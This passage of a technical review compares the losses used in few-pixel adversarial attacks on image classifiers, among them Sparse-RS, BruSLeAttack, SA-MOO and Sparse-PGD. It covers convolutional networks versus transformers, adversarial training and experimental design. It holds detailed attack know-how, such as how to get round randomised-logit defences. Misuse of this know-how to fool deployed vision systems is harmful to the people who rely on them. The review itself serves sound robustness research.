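| Untargeted | Margin | 150 | 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 25 and 49 |
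| Targeted | CE | 150 | 100,000 | 98.2% | 95.6% | 4,914 and 6,960 |

Croce and colleagues report slightly higher 50-pixel errors, 98.2% on VGG-16-BN and 95.8% on ResNet-50, because their count includes images that the networks already got wrong.

The targeted attack needed well over 100 times as many queries as the untargeted one with the same number of pixels. This gap is not evidence about the losses, because reaching a randomly chosen class out of 999 is much harder.

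Their theoretical analysis can't separate the losses either. It assumes a linear classifier with two classes, for which CE and the margin give the same search. Suppose an attack that swaps one feature at a time needs k features from among the m most useful, out of d in total. The expected number of queries is then less than

(d − k) · k · (ln k + 2) / (m − k).

An ImageNet image has 150,528 features. If any 150 of the best 15,000 are good enough, finding them takes at most about 10,650 queries, while measuring the effect of every feature separately would take around 150,000. The proof uses only whether each swap makes the loss better or worse.

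Attacks that estimate a gradient from queries depend on the size of the loss. Croce and colleagues built two such attacks for comparison. Both attacks change the image slightly in opposite directions along a random vector and divide the difference in loss by the distance. If CE rounds to the same value at both points, the estimated gradient is zero. With 50 pixels, the stronger attack succeeded on 49.1% of images against VGG-16-BN and 38.0% against ResNet-50. These networks were undefended, so inaccurate gradient estimates are a more likely explanation for the gap than rounding.

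Croce and colleagues tested Sparse-RS with different random seeds, starting swap fractions and schedules, but not with different losses. Across ten seeds, the success rate with 50 pixels had a standard deviation of 0.4 points on VGG-16-BN and 0.7 on ResNet-50, so one run per loss couldn't reliably detect a difference of less than a point or two.

### When the loss and the swap fraction change together

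Later evaluations don't always use the original settings. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* ran Sparse-RS from the official Sparse-AutoAttack code, whose evaluation settings use CE with a starting swap fraction of 0.8 on robust networks and the margin loss with a fraction of 0.3 on standard ones. Comparing the robust and standard results can't show which loss is better, because the networks and swap fractions also differ.

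The same study includes a closer comparison. The version of Gradient-guided Random Search without gradients makes the same random swaps as Sparse-RS but always accepts them by the margin. On robust networks, both versions then start with a swap fraction of 0.8 and differ mainly in the loss. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, with five pixels allowed on the undefended network, 20 on the other CIFAR-10 networks and 50 on ImageNet:

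| Network | Loss in official Sparse-RS | Official Sparse-RS | Same swaps, accepted by margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | Margin | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ (Gowal) | CE | 7.2 | 7.5 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ (Sehwag) | CE | 9.2 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 (Sehwag) | CE | 10.9 | 12.2 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against Sparse-PGD | CE | 61.4 | 61.8 |
| ImageNet, trained against L∞ (Salman) | CE | 11.0 | 10.6 |
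| ImageNet, trained against L∞ (Wong) | CE | 10.8 | 9.2 |

CE did slightly better on the four robust CIFAR-10 networks, and the margin did slightly better on the two ImageNet networks. Zhang and colleagues reported the reverse pattern for LP-BFGS, where CE did better on ImageNet. But the gaps are small. The two versions differ by 0.3 points on the undefended network even though both use the margin there, so the swap fraction, differences in the code or chance can produce a gap of that size. On the two ImageNet networks together, the margin version alone succeeded on 26 images and the official version alone on 16. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in six.

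### Keeping the loss and the size apart

Sparse-RS does not limit the size of its changes. Adding a size penalty to its loss would require choosing a constant c, and rescaling the loss could then change which images the search keeps. Williams and Li avoid this in *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation* by treating the loss and the size as separate goals.

Their attack, SA-MOO, keeps two candidate images. In each round, it creates new candidates by exchanging pixels between the two and swapping others at random, and then keeps the best two of the old and new images. Each colour value of a changed pixel moves by −1, 0 or 1, and allowing 0 lets the attack undo unnecessary changes. The ranking follows three rules:

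- An image that fools the classifier beats one that doesn't.
- If neither image fools the classifier, the one with the lower loss wins.
- If both do, the one with the smaller L2 norm wins.

The loss is again the margin for untargeted attacks and CE for targeted ones. It guides the search only until the attack first succeeds, and the attack then uses its remaining queries to shrink the perturbation. Raising the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer therefore brings no benefit, much as in a penalty attack that uses the margin loss with κ = 0.

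Williams and Li compared their ranking with the conventional one, in which an image beats another only if it is at least as good on both goals and better on one. They also put their ranking into Sparse-RS. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against dense attacks, with up to 24 pixels and 1,000 queries, the results were as follows. (The labels follow their text, because the caption of their table appears to swap the targeted and untargeted results.)

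| Attack | Untargeted success | Pixels changed | Targeted success | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-MOO | 84.4% | 15.0 | 44.2% | 18.4 |
| SA-MOO, conventional ranking | 82.5% | 19.6 | 8.6% | 23.5 |
| Sparse-RS, new ranking | 83.5% | 21.1 | 44.2% | 21.2 |

The conventional ranking probably fails in targeted attacks because it can't place a more heavily altered image above a barely altered one, even when the more heavily altered image is much closer to success. The barely altered image can then occupy one of the two places in a population of two. The targeted attacks also used a different loss from the untargeted ones, but the longer path to a chosen class is a more likely reason for the failure.

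SA-MOO's perturbations were also smaller, with a reported L2 of 8.0 in the untargeted attack against 14.3 for the adapted Sparse-RS. These can't be ordinary L2 norms, because changing 15 pixels by at most 1 per colour value gives at most √45, or about 6.7. They may be squared norms, in which case the actual norms are closer together.

SA-MOO succeeded on 97.6% of images against an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50 and changed 131 pixels on average, with limits of 150 pixels and 5,000 queries. Under the same limits, the adapted Sparse-RS succeeded on 96.9% and changed 134 pixels on average. Williams and Li varied the ranking and the rates of exchange and random swapping, but kept the same losses.

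### Remembering which pixels helped

Unlike Sparse-RS, which discards what it could learn from failed swaps, *BruSLeAttack* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024) uses them to estimate which pixels matter. It first generates a random image in which every colour value is 0 or 1. This fixes the new colour of each pixel in advance, so the attack only has to search for the k pixels to replace.

The attack keeps a weight for every pixel and updates it by Bayesian inference. The weights are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a set of probabilities. Each weight is its starting value plus

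(a + 0.01) / (n + 0.01) − 1,

where n counts the rounds in which the attack used the pixel, and a counts the times that removing it failed to lower the loss. An untried pixel has a = n = 0 and keeps its full starting weight. A pixel with a = 4 and n = 10 loses 0.60, and one with a = 0 and n = 10 loses 0.999. The attack therefore tends to keep pixels that were hard to remove and replace those that contributed little. When it adds pixels, it also favours those whose new colour differs most from the original.

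This memory depends only on whether the loss rose or fell, so BruSLeAttack would also behave the same under any increasing transformation of its loss. The attack uses the margin for untargeted attacks and CE for targeted ones, both adopted from Sparse-RS. But Vo and colleagues define the classifier's output as probabilities, so their margin, taken literally, is p_y − p_r, which can rank images differently from the margin of logits.

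On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the success rates were:

| Attack | Pixels | Queries | Sparse-RS | BruSLeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 20 | 1,000 | 52.4% | 58.8% |
| Untargeted | 20 | 5,000 | 66.4% | 72.4% |
| Untargeted | 100 | 5,000 | 95.4% | 98.6% |
| Targeted | 500 | 4,000 | 69.3% | 88.6% |
| Targeted | 500 | 10,000 | 94.3% | 97.7% |

Since both attacks use the same kinds of loss, most of the gap must come from how they choose pixels. Fixing the colours in advance doesn't explain the gap, because when Vo and colleagues made the same change to Sparse-RS, its success rate in the fourth row fell slightly, to 67.3%.

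In another comparison, BruSLeAttack and the one-pixel attack each had 1,000 queries per image against a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. BruSLeAttack succeeded on 27.9% of images with one pixel and 86.4% with five, while the one-pixel attack succeeded on 19.5% and 62.3%. The query limit may have hurt the older attack badly, because a population of 400 would use up 1,000 queries in less than two rounds.

One experiment in the paper tests an "alternative loss" by adapting an older attack, SparseEvo, to minimise a loss based on scores instead of the number of changed pixels. The adapted attack reached 68.8% success with 20 pixels, against 90.2% for BruSLeAttack. The experiment doesn't compare CE with the margin.

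*GreedyPixel* (2025) introduced a newer black-box attack, which sets pixels one at a time. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested this attack on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks with a limit of 20 pixels. GreedyPixel left 48–69% of images correctly classified, compared with 6–18% for Sparse-RS. The test gave GreedyPixel the gradients of the attacked network, but the attack uses them only to set the order of the pixels at the start and never revises that order.

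### Incomplete and randomised scores

The scores a real service returns can determine which loss an attacker can use. Vo and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision, which returns a variable-length list of labels with scores that are neither probabilities nor logits. CE needs a probability that takes every class into account, so they used the difference between the scores of the top label and the target label, which needs only two entries from the list. With 250 pixels and 5,000 queries, BruSLeAttack succeeded on every image they tried, while Sparse-RS failed on four.

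Some defences randomise the scores to disrupt the attacker's comparison between images. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) multiplies the logits by a random factor, which changes the scores but not the predicted label. Suppose the current image has a true margin of 2 and the factor is 0.5, so the attacker records a margin of 1. A better image with a true margin of 1.2 and a factor of 1 then looks worse, and a greedy search rejects it. CE has the same weakness, because shrinking the logits makes a correctly classified image look closer to misclassification. The paper reports better protection than other randomised defences on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in tests with BruSLeAttack, which it still calls the state of the art among sparse score-based attacks.

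The difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) might undo this defence. It doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, so the random factor would cancel out, and the attacker could compute it equally well from log-probabilities. But DLR ranks images differently from the margin, so it could slow the search on an undefended network. It also doesn't help against defences that add noise to the image itself, since that noise changes the logits by different amounts.

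## What changes with the classifier's architecture

All four networks in the LP-BFGS study are convolutional, so they build features from small neighbouring regions of an image. Many newer classifiers are transformers, which divide the image into patches and combine information from all of them at once. Few-pixel attacks give different results on the two kinds of network, but most available comparisons also change something else, such as the training, the attack or the number of classes.

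### How a network can affect the choice of loss

After dividing out the factor 1 − p_y, a step that raises CE follows the direction

−∇Z_y + Σ_{j≠y} q_j ∇Z_j, where q_j = p_j / (1 − p_y).

Here q_j is the share of the wrong classes' total probability that belongs to class j. A step that lowers the margin follows −∇Z_y + ∇Z_r, where r is the rival class. The difference between the two directions is

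Σ_{j≠y} q_j (∇Z_j − ∇Z_r).

After rescaling, the losses' gradients differ by at most 1 − q_r times the largest gap between any wrong class's logit gradient and the rival's, where q_r is the rival's share of the wrong-class probability. The gradients therefore point in clearly different directions only if the other wrong classes have a sizeable share of that probability and their logits respond to the pixels differently from the rival's.

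Having more classes can reduce the rival's share, while a larger logit scale increases it. In the cat example, doubling every logit cuts ship's share from 12% to 2%. At a very large scale, rounding errors also affect CE's gradient.

Architecture affects how each logit responds to each pixel. If changing a pixel changes all the wrong logits by the same amount, CE and the margin loss have the same gradient direction, however the probability is spread among the wrong classes. Architecture also affects how quickly the gradient changes as a pixel goes from its old colour to its new one. Training can alter the logits and their gradients, so the better loss can differ between two models with the same architecture.

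Image size changes how hard the attack is for a given pixel budget, even though it doesn't appear in the formula. Two losses can look equal because the budget is so small that both usually fail, or so large that both nearly always succeed.

### ResNets and a transformer under the same attacks

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* includes four convolutional ImageNet networks (ResNets) and one transformer, XCiT-S12. One ResNet-50 had standard training, and the other four networks had adversarial training against L∞ perturbations, in which developers train the network on attacked images. Each cell gives the robust accuracy in per cent under Sparse-RS, followed by the projected version of Sparse-PGD:

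| Network | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 20.0 / 23.9 | 5.3 / 3.7 | 1.7 / 0.3 |
| ResNet-18 (Salman) | 12.7 / 14.4 | 6.5 / 5.3 | 4.1 / 1.3 |
| ResNet-50 (Salman) | 19.8 / 27.2 | 9.5 / 10.5 | 5.7 / 4.5 |
| ResNet-50 (Wong) | 17.9 / 21.4 | 9.3 / 10.6 | 6.8 / 4.8 |
| XCiT-S12 | 51.2 / 48.0 | 40.3 / 30.5 | 34.0 / 15.9 |

XCiT was by far the hardest network to attack. It was also the only one on which Sparse-PGD was already ahead of Sparse-RS at 20 pixels, and by 100 pixels Sparse-PGD led by 18.1 points. But Sparse-PGD also gained on Sparse-RS on all four ResNets as the pixel budget grew, and was ahead on each of them at 100 pixels. XCiT stands out less in relative terms, because at 100 pixels Sparse-RS failed on about twice as many XCiT images as Sparse-PGD, compared with three times as many on the ResNet-18.

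The gaps in the table can't be attributed to the loss. The two attacks used different losses, but Sparse-PGD also used gradients and about three times as much computation per step. Changing the loss in Sparse-RS would probably not close the 9.8-point gap on XCiT at 50 pixels. A nearly identical search that used the margin to decide which swaps to accept came within 1.6 points of Sparse-RS on two of the robust ResNets, though nobody ran that comparison on XCiT.

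A more likely reason for the gap is that gradients stay useful for longer on XCiT. When the researchers paused their search before step 1,000, swaps drawn using the gradient improved the margin 1.6 times as often as Sparse-RS's random swaps on XCiT, but only 0.5 to 0.8 times as often on the three robust ResNets. If gradients are more informative on a transformer, the loss used to compute them could matter more there. The study's test of CE against the adaptive loss can't show whether it does, because all five networks tested were variants of ResNet-18.

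On CIFAR-10, changing the training norm had much the same effect on which attack won as changing the architecture, so an effect of training can easily be mistaken for one of architecture. Among the five networks trained against L∞ perturbations, Sparse-RS beat Sparse-PGD on all four convolutional ones, while Sparse-PGD won by 6.6 points on XCiT. Sparse-PGD also won, by 2.8 to 5.1 points, on four convolutional networks trained against L2 perturbations.

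### A rough training loss

Adversarial training has a loss of its own, which measures how badly the network does on the worst perturbation an attack can find. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, studied why this loss is hard to minimise under a pixel budget. Suppose a training step changes the network's weights from θ₁ to θ₂, and the worst perturbation changes from δ₁ to δ₂. They prove that the gradient with respect to the weights changes by at most

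A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + B‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + C,

where A, B and C depend on the network. As the training steps get smaller, the A term shrinks towards zero, but the B term may not. A tiny change in the weights can make a completely different set of pixels the worst one, and the gradient can then jump.

Such jumps can be larger under a pixel budget than under the usual dense limits. CIFAR-10 training typically allows changes to 120 pixels, or 360 features, so two perturbations with no pixels in common can be as far apart as 720 in L1 distance. Under an L∞ limit of 8/255, the distance between two perturbations is at most 193.

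Zhong and colleagues also compared the training gradients produced by a one-step attack and a long attack. The gradients were 15.8 apart on average when the attacks could change only one pixel, and less than 0.001 apart for dense perturbations. The pixel budget may not account for the whole gap, because each norm had a separately trained network.

After training against a one-step few-pixel attack, a PreActResNet-18 (a variant of ResNet-18) had a robust accuracy of 0.0% with 20 pixels, compared with 36.2% after training against a 20-step attack. The network had learned to resist only changes to the one-step attack's poorly chosen pixels. Making the changes to those pixels smaller didn't expose the weakness, so the problem was which pixels the attack chose.

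The remedy, called Fast-LS-l0, smooths the training loss in two ways. It replaces the all-or-nothing labels with soft ones based on the network's own earlier predictions, and it mixes the loss on attacked images with the loss on clean ones. It also adds random noise to some pixels. These are the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 with 20 pixels, after three kinds of one-step training:

| Training | PreActResNet-18 | ConvNeXt-T | Swin-T |
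|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| sTRADES | 31.0% | 71.0% | 43.2% |
| Fast-LS-l0 | 63.0% | 78.6% | 58.9% |

The table shows no general advantage for convolutional networks (PreActResNet-18 and ConvNeXt-T) or for the transformer (Swin-T). With Fast-LS-l0, the two convolutional networks are 15.6 points apart, while Swin-T is only 4.1 points behind PreActResNet-18. The order also depends on the training, since Swin-T beats PreActResNet-18 by 12.2 points with sTRADES. Zhong and colleagues note that transformers perform poorly on small datasets without pretraining, which may explain Swin-T's result.

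The same study also varied the loss used by the attack during training. One version of sTRADES attacks with CE, and another raises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probabilities for the altered image have moved from those for the original. The gradient of this divergence with respect to each logit is the class's new probability minus its old one, so it is close to CE's gradient when the network was almost certain of the right answer on the original image. On PreActResNet-18, robust accuracy was 31.0% after training with the CE attack and 55.4% with the KL attack. This 24-point gap almost disappeared when the researchers added soft labels and noise to both versions, which then reached 63.0% and 62.6%, respectively.

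Even on a fixed architecture, the training method can also change the gap between the accuracies two attacks leave. On a PreActResNet-18 trained with 20-step sTRADES, Sparse-RS left 61.8% of images correctly classified and projected Sparse-PGD left 84.6%. When the network was trained with Fast-LS-l0 instead, the figures were 65.4% and 67.2%.

### CE and DLR on three architectures

The clearest sign of a loss interacting with architecture comes from dense attacks, not few-pixel ones. Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, ran APGD on CIFAR-10 networks with an L∞ limit of 8/255, using CE and the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR). They trained each architecture in several ways. TRADES is a form of adversarial training, while ConjMask replaces the pixels with the largest products of colour value and gradient during fine-tuning. LogitReg adds a penalty on the spread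 of the logits. The robust accuracies, with CE first and DLR second, were:

| Training | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 | ViT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 43.9% / 42.3% | 30.5% / 28.1% | 32.5% / 35.5% |
| ConjMask | 77.0% / 1.3% | 68.3% / 0.2% | 29.5% / 14.0% |
| ConjMask and LogitReg | 36.9% / 43.3% | 21.9% / 28.4% | 14.6% / 15.9% |

After TRADES training, DLR was the stronger loss on the two convolutional networks, by 1.7 and 2.4 points, while CE was stronger on the one transformer, ViT-Tiny, by 3.1 points. If the tests used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, these gaps are too large to be sampling error. But the table has only one transformer and one trained copy of each network, so the difference between architectures could be specific to these copies.

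The other rows show that training can matter far more. On ResNet-18, DLR beat CE by 75.7 points with ConjMask, but CE led by 6.4 points after LogitReg was added. Both attacks search the same set of allowed images, so a network that DLR reduces to 1.3% can't have a true robust accuracy of 77%, although the researchers describe ConjMask's robustness as depending on the attacker's objective. The CE attack missed most of the adversarial images. A very large logit scale could be the cause, which would explain why CE recovered when LogitReg penalized the spread of the logits. The study doesn't report the size of the logits, so this is a guess.

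These results may not carry over to few-pixel attacks, where DLR gave Sparse-PGD no improvement.

### Losses built for transformers

CE and the margin loss use only the network's output. Transformers combine patches through attention, so an attacker can also target attention directly. Each patch has a query vector and a key vector, and the dot product of one patch's query with another's key determines how much the first draws on the second. A softmax turns these products into attention weights that sum to one.

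*Attention-Fool*, the attack in *Give Me Your Attention* (2022), raises the dot products that involve the attacked patch, so that the rest of the image attends heavily to it. The attack changes one 16 × 16 patch (256 adjacent pixels). It reduced accuracy to 0% on two small transformers, ViT-T and DeiT-T, and to 1.9% on the larger ViT-B-384, where the patch covers only 0.17% of the image.

*Patch-Fool* (2022) also attacks a patch through attention, but its loss uses the attention weights after the softmax. *Give Me Your Attention* compared the two kinds of loss with the same optimiser and without Patch-Fool's method of choosing a patch, and found Patch-Fool's loss weaker. The explanation resembles Carlini and Wagner's argument for using logits instead of probabilities. The derivative of an attention weight a with respect to its own dot product is proportional to a(1 − a), so a patch that starts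 with a weight near zero gives the attacker almost no gradient.

Attention losses make it harder to compare architectures fairly, because a convolutional network has no attention to target. *Give Me Your Attention* attacked its transformers with CE and with attention losses, but its convolutional network, a ResNet-50, only with CE. Trying several losses is likely to do more damage than trying one. *Patch-Fool* reports that transformers were more vulnerable than convolutional networks to its attack, but that the ranking depended on how many pixels changed within each patch and by how much.

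The transformer XCiT looked much more robust than the ResNets under scattered few-pixel attacks, which seems to conflict with the patch results. The results may differ because a whole altered patch can dominate attention more easily than 50 scattered pixels, each a tiny part of its patch. XCiT also had adversarial training, and it computes attention between feature channels instead of between patches, so these attention losses wouldn't apply to it directly.

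Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, also found transformers, especially ViTs, more resistant to attacks that favour sparse changes. They limited the perturbation with ℓp norms ranging from p = 1 to p = 2. Near p = 1, the attacks on these transformers had to alter a large share of the pixels. The best balance between sparsity and smoothness was at a p of about 1.3 for convolutional networks and often 1.4 to 1.5 for transformers. They didn't compare losses or cap the number of pixels an attack could change.

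### Transfer from one network to another

An attacker without access to a network can build adversarial images on a different one and hope that they transfer. Zhong and Liu tested this with 20 pixels on two convolutional CIFAR-10 networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, both with standard training. The attack success rates were:

| Attack | VGG-11 to itself | VGG-11 to ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 to itself | ResNet-18 to VGG-11 |
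|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS | 53.9% | 28.4% | 33.0% | 37.4% |
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 58.0% | 43.9% | 50.8% | 48.0% |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 64.9% | 40.0% | 52.7% | 56.7% |

Both versions of Sparse-PGD transferred better than Sparse-RS in both directions. But they also succeeded more often on the network they attacked, which accounts for part of the difference in transfer.

Two of the attacks on ResNet-18 succeeded more often on VGG-11 than on ResNet-18 itself. This is possible because a perturbation that fails on one network can still fool another. Elsewhere in their paper, Zhong and Liu define the success rate as one minus robust accuracy, so it includes images the network misclassifies without an attack. If they did the same here, some of the apparent transfer is VGG-11's error on unperturbed images. The rates on the attacked networks are also surprisingly low, given that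 Sparse-PGD fooled a standard ResNet-18 on every image in their main test with the same budget. The transfer test presumably used a much weaker search.

The experiment compares attacks rather than losses, so it doesn't show whether a loss that produces more confident errors also improves transfer. It might, since Carlini and Wagner's dense attacks transferred more often at higher κ, although both of their networks were digit classifiers. Sparse-PGD also normally stops at the first wrong label, where the image may be only just past the decision boundary, so a second network with a slightly different boundary could still classify it correctly.

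A few-pixel attacker has less room to raise confidence, because the pixels can quickly reach their extreme colours. The extra confidence may also depend on details of the attacked network that another network doesn't share. To test whether confidence explains a difference in transfer, a researcher could run CE and the margin loss until both reached the same confidence on the first network, and then compare their success on the second. If CE transferred better only when it reached a higher confidence, the benefit would come from continuing the attack, which the margin loss could also do with a large κ.

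### Designing a fair comparison

Researchers would need to vary one property of the network at a time to find out whether architecture changes which loss works best. They could train a convolutional network and a transformer on the same images, with standard and adversarially trained versions of each. They would need several independently trained copies of each version, because a single transformer may not be typical of transformers.

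The logit scale is easier to isolate because multiplying every logit by a positive constant leaves the predicted labels unchanged. Any change in the attack's success must then come from the loss or from how the attack responds to the scale. To vary the number of classes without retraining, researchers could delete most of a 1,000-class network's logits and attack only images from the remaining classes. The images would be harder to attack because there would be fewer incorrect classes to move them into, so researchers would also have to adjust the pixel budget.

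A study should set the pixel budget k separately for each network. Duhme and colleagues chose the strength of their attacks so that every network's accuracy fell to about a third of its original level. A few-pixel study could choose k so that a reference attack succeeds on about half of the images, which leaves the most room for a difference between losses to appear.

Two experiments should then compare the losses on the same images. In the first, both attacks would change the same pixels, selected in advance by a rule that doesn't involve either loss. In the second, each attack would use its own loss to select the pixels. If CE did better only in the second experiment, its advantage would come from finding better pixels, not better colours.

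Both losses also need to be tested with the same optimiser, starting points, stopping rule and amount of computation. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counts a forward pass as one unit and a backward pass as two, so attacks with and without gradients can be compared. Settings such as the step size and κ should be tuned separately for each loss, with the same number of trials, on images that aren't used in the final test. Since the LP-BFGS results depended on the optimiser, the comparison would be more convincing with at least two optimisers.

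Statistical comparisons of two losses should account for both being tested on the same images. McNemar's test does this by counting only the images on which exactly one attack succeeds. On XCiT with 50 pixels, Gradient-guided Random Search left 26.4% of 1,000 images correctly classified, and the ensemble Sparse-AutoAttack left 28.4%. Treated as independent samples, the two results differ by about one standard error. But the random search alone succeeded on 50 images and the ensemble alone on 30, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 3% of the time if the two attacks were equally strong.

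If two losses disagree on 5% of the images, a study needs about 3,900 images to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one percentage point. It should also repeat each attack with several random seeds and report how many images at least one loss broke, because two attacks that break similar numbers of images can succeed on different ones. This happened on XCiT, where the random search and the ensemble together reduced robust accuracy to 23.4%.
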